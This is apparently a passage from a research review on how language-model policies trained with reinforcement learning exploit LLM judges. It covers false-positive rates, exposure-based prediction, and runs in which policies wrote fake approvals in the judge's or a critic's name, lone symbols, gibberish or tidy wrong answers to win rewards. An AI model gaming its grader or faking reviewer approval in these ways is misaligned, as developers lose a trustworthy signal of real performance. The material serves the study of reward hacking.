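Blocking the ten known responses would not have solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to three of the openings, and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted them 26.3% of the time on average on the arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, a more aggressive search found strings that pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound, because a policy may never write such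 strings. More natural additions fooled judges based on Llama 27.5% to 58% of the time, and those based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of tricks on 16 judges, using 471 maths problems and 13 kinds of bad answer. These included random characters, unsupported claims to be correct, text made to look like the judge's own verdict, and instructions addressed to the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, was fooled 77.9% of the time by an unsupported claim that the answer could be proved, but only 5.5% of the time by random characters. Most of the other judges had different weaknesses, so a judge that rejects one kind of empty answer may still accept another.

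### Size, instructions and reasoning

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because it agreed with people barely more often than it would by chance. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

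The researchers suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response they are supposed to grade. They had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, hiding the question should reduce false positives, and it did for Qwen2.5-72B. Its average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder set of maths problems. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

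Huang and colleagues appear to contradict the finding about size. In their tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the bad answers on average, while the mathematics version of the same model accepted 12.0%. But their instructions to general-purpose judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense, which probably explains much of the difference. The false-positive rate therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a developer who changes the instructions needs to test the judge again.

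Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts, with mixed results. Because they combined the two changes, the effect of each is unknown. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and its rate on the arithmetic problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The two Llama models mostly improved.

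Wahi's code judge did better when it had to write its reasons before its score. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric had not helped, but this change raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is five more directories out of 54 than in the previous round, and three more than with the original instructions, so the gain could partly be luck. Wahi also measured agreement on real code, and Zhao's results show that a judge can agree well with people on real answers and still accept empty ones.

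Huang and colleagues argue that writing out its reasoning can make a judge easier to fool, because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning before the verdict. They found much lower false-positive rates in xVerify, a family of judges trained to give a verdict directly. The smaller of the two xVerify models they tested, with only half a billion parameters, accepted at most 0.4% of the bad answers in the six kinds of attack they report in most detail. But xVerify's training also differed in other ways from that of the other judges, so the lack of written reasoning may not explain its resistance.

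### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the mistakes of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge by training it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that GPT-4o agreed with. They tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which include the difficult cases where a correct answer has an unusual form. Training raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

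They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with each version of the judge, which saw only the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. The policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks was 57.3% with the original judge, 55.6% with the more accurate judge, and 55.0% with the checker alone. In the run with the more accurate judge, the reward surged after about 450 steps while the policy's real performance fell. The policy had learned to write a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish.

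The researchers detected the exploit by having GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the policy's answers at each checkpoint. GPT-4o had agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, but Zhao and colleagues' tests show that it sometimes accepts empty ones. If it did so here, the real gap was larger than the measured one. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of exploitation on a second set of maths problems and a set of general science questions. After the science run, the policy scored 35.9% on a test of graduate-level questions, down from 36.4% before training.

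Testing the judges before training might not have warned the researchers which one the policy would fool. The more accurate judge accepted symbol-only answers 29.5% of the time, but the original judge, which the policy did not learn to fool, accepted them 23.6% of the time. Gibberish fooled the more accurate judge about half as often as the original (10.6% against 20.8%), yet the policy used gibberish against it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws.

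An average over a whole kind of answer may also hide the one answer that matters. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges with a lone "{", one of the symbols that Huang's policy had learned to write. The more accurate judge accepted it on 63% of the problems and the original judge on 13%. Exposure also depends on how often the policy writes the symbol, which these rates don't measure.

The larger xVerify model did well in training as well as in the static tests. When Huang and colleagues ran the same training with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grading throughout. This single run shows that such a judge can stay accurate during training, but not how reliably it does so.

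### Judges released in 2026

Most of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lyu and colleagues ran similar tests on two open models from 2026, using 14 kinds of bad answer on the same 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one conventional opening on 1.5% of the problems and hardly anything else. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected almost everything except the lone "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of the problems, even though its instructions left out the question and included a rule to reject nonsense. The model would have looked nearly perfect in a test that omitted that symbol.

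*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares newer models on about 250 verdicts each. With basic instructions, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, Claude Sonnet 5 made eight and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 13. Claude and Gemini had similar accuracy, 96.8% and 94.8%, but only one of Claude's mistakes was too lenient, while all of Gemini's were. Training would reward a model for exploiting lenient mistakes. Longer instructions cut Gemini's mistakes to five but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's from one to 44, nearly all of them too strict.

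Strong judges disagree more when the criteria leave room for interpretation. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked medical answers against 454 rubric criteria. All three gave the same verdict on 81.5% of the criteria. If each criterion was either met or not, at least one judge was wrong on each of the remaining 18.5%. All three may also have been wrong on some of the criteria where they agreed.

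Long tasks are harder to judge, partly because the judge may not see the evidence it needs. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of the errors made by eight judges were false positives. When an attempt ran past 16 steps, average accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which weren't enough to confirm that the agent had finished the whole task. More reasoning helped weaker judges but did little for the strongest. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting.

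All these tests use a fixed set of outputs, but a policy's outputs change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a reference-free judge that graded answers from models of increasing strength. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% for weak models to 83% for strong ones, although the judge had not changed. That study involved no reinforcement learning. According to the review, nobody has directly measured how far static tests understate the false positives that a policy produces during training.

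## Training runs scored with a hidden answer key

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers measure how training changes a judge's errors. The judge's verdict is the policy's only reward, and the researchers use the hidden answer key to check whether the policy's accuracy rises with the reward.

If the judge's reward and the accuracy measured against the hidden answer key both rise, the model is getting better at mathematics, but if only the reward rises, it is getting better at satisfying the judge. A control run uses the same model and problems but takes its reward from the key. Everything else about the training is the same, so a change that appears only in the run with the judge must come from the judge's verdicts.

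### The reward rose while accuracy fell

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the AIME, using half of the problems for training and the other half to measure progress. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was grading a stronger one. They instructed the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language.

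The researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the key with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when the verdicts match the key perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN the numbers of false ones, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The earlier example of ten answers had three true positives, four true negatives, two false positives and one false negative. Its coefficient is (12 − 2)/√600, or about 0.41. A judge that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones scores 0, however many answers it accepts. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training.

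The reward on the unseen problems kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the coefficient fell steadily. These results combine three runs with different random seeds. In a single control run, a policy rewarded according to the answer key reached 77.3% accuracy.

Training against the judge at first raised the policy's accuracy in mathematics by about six percentage points, but accuracy then fell. A developer without the answer key could not have used the early gain, because the reward did not show when accuracy had peaked. The true score also rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments with preference models, but in most of Wang's runs accuracy hardly rose.

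Training against a judge doesn't always make a model worse, though a short run may end before any decline begins. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 GRPO steps with a judge built on the same model as the policy raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72.2% to 75.5%. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, so the judge produced about 70% of the gain that the answer key did. Random rewards made no detectable difference.

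Kenton and colleagues also repeated their runs with a fifth of the training problems. The policy rewarded by the key then did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The reward of the policy trained with the judge differed much less between old and new problems. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn habits from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them on all the others.

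Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained alone against an LLM judge learned to exploit it. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents this. Their results are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they always used the same small model as the judge, sometimes with its reasoning restricted.

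### Fake approvals and shorter verdicts

The policy's exploitation was easy to see in its outputs. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of outputs contained comments written as if by the judge or by a critic called Bob. When training was 60% complete, nearly all did. The policy also used authoritative language, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts, and called problems flawed even though its instructions said every question was solvable.

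Bob's name came from those instructions, which Kenton and colleagues wrote for experiments in which a second player, Bob, criticises each solution. The instructions told the policy that Bob would look for any possible error and that the policy had to convince a judge. The single-player runs had no Bob. Training can reinforce only text that the policy already writes sometimes, so naming these characters probably made the fake approvals more likely. A prompt that mentioned neither a critic nor a judge might have led to different tricks.

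The judge's behaviour changed too. Its replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. It repeated the policy's steps and accepted claims that the policy had not justified. Because the judge's weights were frozen, these changes must have come from the text it was reading. A judge that works through less of a problem will probably catch fewer errors, but the researchers did not test whether the shorter replies caused the wrong verdicts.

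Another single-player experiment suggests that, early on, the judge still favoured correct answers. The researchers told the policy to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at a similar level to the ordinary run's. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

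### One accepted wrong answer

A transcript from later in training shows several of these habits together. In the problem, from the 1988 AIME, a boss delivers nine letters during the day, numbered 1 to 9 in order, and puts each on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime, the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible after lunch?

The policy correctly stated that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, and that the secretary would type them from the highest number to the lowest. It then assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. Each of the seven earlier letters is either in the pile or not, so the policy counted 2⁷ possibilities and answered 128.

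The correct answer is 704. *1988 AIME Problem 15*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, considers two cases. If the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch, there are 128 possible orders for the remaining letters. If letter 9 and k of the earlier letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places among them, because it may arrive at any time in the afternoon. Summing over every possible set of remaining earlier letters gives another 576 orders. The policy counted only the 128 orders that begin with letter 9. It quoted the problem's remark that there might be no letters left to type, which contradicted its own assumption that letter 9 was always left.

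After the calculation, the policy wrote a list of points in Bob's name, each confirming a step, and added that Bob could find no flaws. It then wrote several passages in the judge's name, praising the logic as clean and easy to trace. The output also contained remarks such as "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The actual judge then restated the argument, called it sound and accepted the answer. It did not notice that its restatement put letter 9 at the end of the typing order, while the policy had put it at the beginning.

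The transcript can't show whether the fake approvals influenced the judge. The judge's reply doesn't mention them, and the solution may have been plausible enough without them. Kenton and colleagues report that such behaviours accompanied high rewards for wrong answers, but don't report rerunning the judge with the approvals removed. The policy also wrote about what it needed "to be rewarded", but it may have been repeating its prompt, which had used almost the same words, rather than planning to deceive.

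### Wrong answers without obvious tricks

Zhou's main experiment used one model, Qwen3-4B, as both the policy and the judge on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Zhou told the policy to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working, and turned off the longer reasoning it would normally do first. This kept the policy's accuracy near 20%, so the judge had many wrong answers it could accept.

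In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. Zhou then paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which made the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou tested the policy on 1,319 separate questions and checked its answers against the key.

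The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three seeds, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was already 51 percentage points before training, and it widened to about 74. Over five rounds in a longer experiment, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change significantly.

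Because one model played both roles, training the policy could also have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou therefore had the original model judge the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. With larger models in both roles, the share rose from 44% to 93% at 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

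The control run shows that the judge's reward caused the change. Zhou kept the data and the DPO algorithm the same, but chose the preferred answers by exact match with the key. The judge–truth gap moved by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The small improvement in the control also suggests that this policy could learn little in so short a run, even with perfect feedback.

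Zhou describes the new wrong answers that the judge accepted as cleanly structured but arithmetically wrong. They contained no fake approvals or strange symbols. On average they were shorter than before, so a preference for long answers can't explain why the judge accepted more of them.

Results were less consistent with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. When Zhou used it as both policy and judge, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, with no change in accuracy, but did not rise in the other two. In those three runs, the outputs became longer, and at least 40% of them hit the length limit, up from 14%. So exploitation under DPO depends partly on chance, and it doesn't always make wrong answers shorter. A smaller replication with Llama-3.1-8B also showed a weaker effect. At the start, that model accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65%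 for Qwen3-4B.

### Other judges accepted the same errors

If Qwen3-4B's wrong answers exploited a quirk of Qwen3-4B alone, a different judge should catch them. Zhou tested this by giving the policy's answers from before and after training to four other judges that had not taken part in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted and J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

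| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Qwen3-14B, which is 3.5 times the size of the policy, still accepted 77% of them. Judges from all three families accepted 255 wrong answers to questions where they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer. This is hard to explain by a weakness specific to one judge.

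The transfer was only partial. The false-positive rate rose by 20 to 25 points for the larger Qwen judges and by 15 for Gemma, but by only 9 for Llama, so some of what the policy learned may have been specific to the Qwen family. Before training, all of the judges already accepted roughly half or more of the wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the errors would have fooled a judge that was strict at the start.

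J also decreased for every judge, to nearly zero for several. The judges stayed the same, but the policy's answers changed until the verdicts gave little information about which answers were correct.

The transfer shows that these judges share weaknesses, but this may be because they check the working in similar ways rather than because they all score plausibility.

### Open appeals and ordinary mistakes

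The policies in the two sets of experiments fooled their judges in quite different ways. Kenton and colleagues' policy addressed the judge openly. The policies in Zhou's experiments with Qwen wrote short solutions with mistakes, and Wang, who also trained small models on GSM8K, describes the exploits in those runs as ordinary wrong solutions. The table sorts the main behaviours by the earlier definitions of lying, cheating and trickery.

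| Behaviour | Where it appeared | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the name of the judge or a critic | Kenton and colleagues | Trickery, and also lying, because nobody had reviewed the answer |
| Confident assurances that the answer is right | Kenton and colleagues | Trickery, and also lying when the answer is wrong |
| Declaring a sound problem flawed | Kenton and colleagues | Lying, and also cheating if it earns a pass |
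| A shortcut that skips the hard part of the problem | Kenton and colleagues | Cheating if it replaces the work, otherwise an ordinary mistake |
| A tidy solution with an arithmetic error | Zhou and Wang | Ordinary mistake |

In the last row, training on the judge's verdicts changed which errors the policy made, so that the remaining errors were ones the judge tended to miss. "Deception" may not be the right word for this, and it can be seen only by comparing many answers from before and after training.

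A person reading a few of Kenton's outputs would notice comments signed by the judge, and a text search could find them. But the comments eventually appeared in nearly every output, so they could not help a developer pick out the wrong answers. A text search can't find Zhou's errors, so a reader has to check the arithmetic. That is feasible for primary-school problems, but checking is much harder for the tasks on which developers most need a judge.

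The amount of training, as well as the prompts, may explain why the policies learned such different things. Zhou's policies had at most 96 small updates per round, and DPO discourages large departures from the starting model. Kenton's policy trained for much longer. It could also write at length, whereas Zhou asked for a compact format and told the judge to distrust any instructions inside an answer. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most.

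The two kinds of exploit can also occur together. The answer about the secretary's letters contained a plausible mathematical mistake as well as the fake approvals. Removing the approvals would have left the mistake, which might have passed by itself.

### Limits of the answer-key experiments

These training runs covered competition mathematics and primary-school arithmetic, where every problem has one correct final answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may be worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no such answer. Zhou found a similar effect in programming, although without training a policy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. Choosing the program it rated highest, instead of a random one, widened the gap between its acceptance rate and the pass rate on hidden tests from 20 percentage points to 59. The chosen programs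 passed the tests 29% of the time, and random ones 27%.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) compared judges with answer keys on factual questions. In 814 training runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer from memory or to abstain. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. When a judge rejected correct answers, the effects spread much further. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal this loss, so researchers who look only at averages can miss serious damage even with a hidden key.

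The key also counts a right answer reached by faulty reasoning as correct. In Kenton's experiments, the judge also had conflicting instructions. It was supposed to judge the final answer, but also to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. A judge that followed the second rule could reject a correct answer, which the researchers' measure would count as an error. Some of the measured disagreement between the judge and the key may therefore come from this conflict rather than poor judgement.

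The 74-point gap in Zhou's main experiment depends heavily on turning off the policy's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the policies started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. In one of these runs the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them. The policy was already 89% truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and there the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. Most current models reason before they answer, so the large gap is a poor estimate of the gap they would show on easy arithmetic. It is more relevant to problems they still often get wrong after reasoning, and all the exploitation Lyu and colleagues observed in their own training runs occurred on hard problems.

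## Experiments on task difficulty and judge strength

"Complex" can mean several things in the claim that judges are easier to fool on complex tasks. A task may be hard to solve but easy to check, like a sudoku. It may have clear rules but take a long time to check, like a company's accounts. Or people may disagree about what counts as success, as they do even about a short poem. A research project can have all three difficulties.

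The training experiments in this section cover only problems that are hard to solve, specifically math problems with short answers and a hidden answer key. For work that takes a long time to check, researchers have measured judges' errors on fixed sets of transcripts. For work without agreed criteria, the claim that difficulty makes exploitation worse is still supported mainly by argument.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

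Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first. Exposure is a pattern's frequency multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers consist only of "Thought process:" and the judge accepts half of those. With 256 answers per training step, the policy receives 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 undeserved rewards per step.

The experiments covered 14 kinds of empty answer, such as lone symbols, gibberish and unsupported claims to be correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced them by itself, with only 19 among 174,760 sampled answers. Even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded the policy for them about eight times in a 300-step run.

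The researchers therefore had to seed the patterns. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared once at each rate.

They then did 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, all of which could see the correct answer. Four judges were used in 24 runs, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. The other three judges were used in nine runs on hard problems, and the last three runs used a policy without seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that were wrong, followed the pattern and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

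The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs, and it was the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs, it was neither. The policy exploited no patterns in the three runs without seeding.

Replacing a quarter of the examples is a heavy intervention, so Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one of these runs, the policy claimed in 2.1% of its samples that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of the problems. The policy claimed in 0.6% of its samples that theorems proved the answer, and the judge accepted this on 90%. The policy exploited the claim about algorithms first, which had an exposure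 of 3.3 compared with 1.4 for the claim about theorems, although the judge was more lenient about theorems. Exposure predicted correctly in all six runs.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. In the main runs, a pattern took off after it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time before it took off. In the runs with the first four judges, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. In the nine runs with the other three judges, that threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in all but one.

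These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy fooled their more accurate judge but not the original. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against each judge on hard problems. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. That was the only run against the original judge in which any pattern's exposure passed the threshold.

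Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In six of the runs, another pattern increased rapidly later, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. A policy can therefore start with a trick it already uses often and move on to one that works better.

### Blocking a known trick

A developer who knows that a judge accepts some string could reject every answer that consists of it. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of their runs with one pattern always rejected. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because it had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. The policy found another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the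 other.

Before these four runs, the researchers used exposure to predict which pattern the policy would adopt once another was blocked, and recorded their predictions. They were right in three runs, while predictions based on the false-positive rate alone were wrong in all four. In the fourth run, exposure favoured text that imitated a system message. The judge accepted this text on 30% of the problems, but it also accepted about 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the imitation gave the policy little advantage.

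### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues had the original policy try each problem eight times. They classed problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. The policy's average accuracy was 17% on the hard problems and 76% on the easy ones.

Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of the empty answers in both groups, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems. The researchers attribute the difference in exploitation to the way GRPO converts rewards into updates.

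The strength of a GRPO update depends on an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, the average reward is q, and an accepted answer exceeds it by 1 − q. The standard deviation, with the usual correction for a small sample, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the advantage of an accepted answer:

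√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer's advantage is √(5.6/1.6), or 1.87, at an acceptance rate of q = 0.2, and √(2.52/5.12), or 0.70, at q = 0.64. The advantage for an accepted trick is therefore about 2.7 times as large on a hard problem, where it may be the only accepted answer in its group, as on an easy one.

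By the same calculation, a rejected answer has an advantage of −0.47 on hard problems (q = 0.2) and −1.25 on easy ones (q = 0.64). If a trick fools the judge half the time, its average advantage on hard problems is (1.87 − 0.47)/2 = 0.70, so training makes it more common. On easy problems the average is (0.70 − 1.25)/2 = −0.27, so training makes it rarer. A trick becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, and on easy problems most of those answers are correct.

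Lyu and colleagues found that exposure predicted exploitation even better once they took this into account. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, rose from 0.974 for plain exposure to 0.993. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but an accepted answer would still have an advantage of 0.80 on the hard problems and 0.36 on the easy ones.

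The hard and easy sets also mixed problems from two sources in different proportions, and the researchers did not train on either source alone. They trained only one policy, a small one, and every answer was a whole number. Because the patterns were seeded, the runs can't show how often they arise naturally, although Zhao's and Huang's larger policies developed similar ones without seeding. The judges could also see the correct answer, so harder problems did not make judging much harder for them, whereas a judge without the answer has to cope with the difficulty too.

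### Accuracy matters more than the name of the benchmark

Zhou's experiments used reference-free judges, and the policies varied widely in accuracy, as the table shows. The largest possible gap is again 1 minus the accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school arithmetic, reasoning turned off | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.735 |
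| Variants of the arithmetic problems, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | – | 0.086 |
| Hard problems from MATH, with reasoning | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.086 | – |
| Programming, with reasoning | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 | – |

Before training, the gap was about six times as large on primary-school arithmetic as on hard competition problems, the opposite of what the benchmark labels would suggest. The policy got most of the arithmetic wrong with its reasoning turned off, but solved most of the competition problems with reasoning on. Zhou concludes that the size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong.

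The two gaps of 0.086 are not equivalent, because the one at 84% accuracy remained after training against the judge, in a single run, while Zhou measured the one on the MATH problems before any training. The MATH gap could still grow to as much as 0.36. The formula for the gap also implies that the judge was already accepting at least 0.086/0.36, or 24%, of the wrong answers to those problems. So the small gap on MATH is not evidence that training on hard mathematics would be safe.

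The error rate only partly explains the gap. On the programming task, the policy's programs failed 73% of the time, yet the gap was less than half as large as on arithmetic, partly because the judge accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers.

Zhou's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because turning off the policy's reasoning also changes how its answers look. Lyu and colleagues compared the same starting policies on different problems and found an effect in the same direction. Both results suggest that a policy is most likely to exploit the judge on problems that are hard for that policy. Better models may still train on such problems, because solved problems contribute nothing to GRPO training, so developers have a reason to replace them with harder ones.

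### The judge's skill and its lead over the policy

A stronger judge should be harder to fool, but there are two possible reasons. Exploitation might depend on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them, or on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Replacing the judge with a better one while keeping the same policy improves both, so it can't separate their effects.

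Wang tried to separate them by testing 12 pairings of two policies with several judges. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and started with 33% and 61% accuracy on primary-school arithmetic. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from several model families. Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC before training, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang defined the gap in ability as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For an AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40.

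To compare judges that began with different false-positive rates, Wang calculated a "fooled fraction" for each policy, which is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the rate has risen by 40 points out of a possible 80, so the fooled fraction is 0.5.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In each, the pairing with the larger gap had the less skilled judge. If the gap determines how quickly the model learns to fool the judge, this should take at least as long in the pairing with the larger gap as in the other.

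| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Gap in ability | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy failed sooner and more completely. In comparison A, it failed 3.5 times as fast when measured with a threshold of 0.5. That threshold exaggerates the difference because it lies just above the level at which the 7-billion-parameter judge settled. With a threshold of 0.3, the judge with the larger lead failed 2.6 times as fast.

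Across the 12 pairings, more skilled judges tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation between AUC and the later fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the gap and the later fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither AUC nor the gap had a correlation with the speed of exploitation that was clearly different from zero, so the evidence about speed comes mainly from the two comparisons in the table.

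Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but across families, size was a poor guide to how well a judge resisted being fooled. The smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.37 against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 against an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, and 0.85 against a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

The judge's strength also affected the policy's accuracy in mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on new problems stayed at 33%. It fell to 9% with the Qwen judge a fifth of that size, and to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge. When the rewards came from the answer key instead, only the larger policy clearly improved, by 5.4 points (95% interval: 1.3 to 9.6).

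Wang also found that rising accuracy during training can be misleading. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the answers sampled during training initially became more accurate. For the smaller policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. But when the policies chose the most probable token at every step, their accuracy on new problems barely changed. In the four such pairings that Wang checked, training had mostly made the policy's random samples more like the answers it was already most likely to give. The same thing happened early in the runs with the answer key. A developer who checked only the training samples against a key could therefore conclude that the policy had become better at mathematics when its answers had mostly become more consistent.

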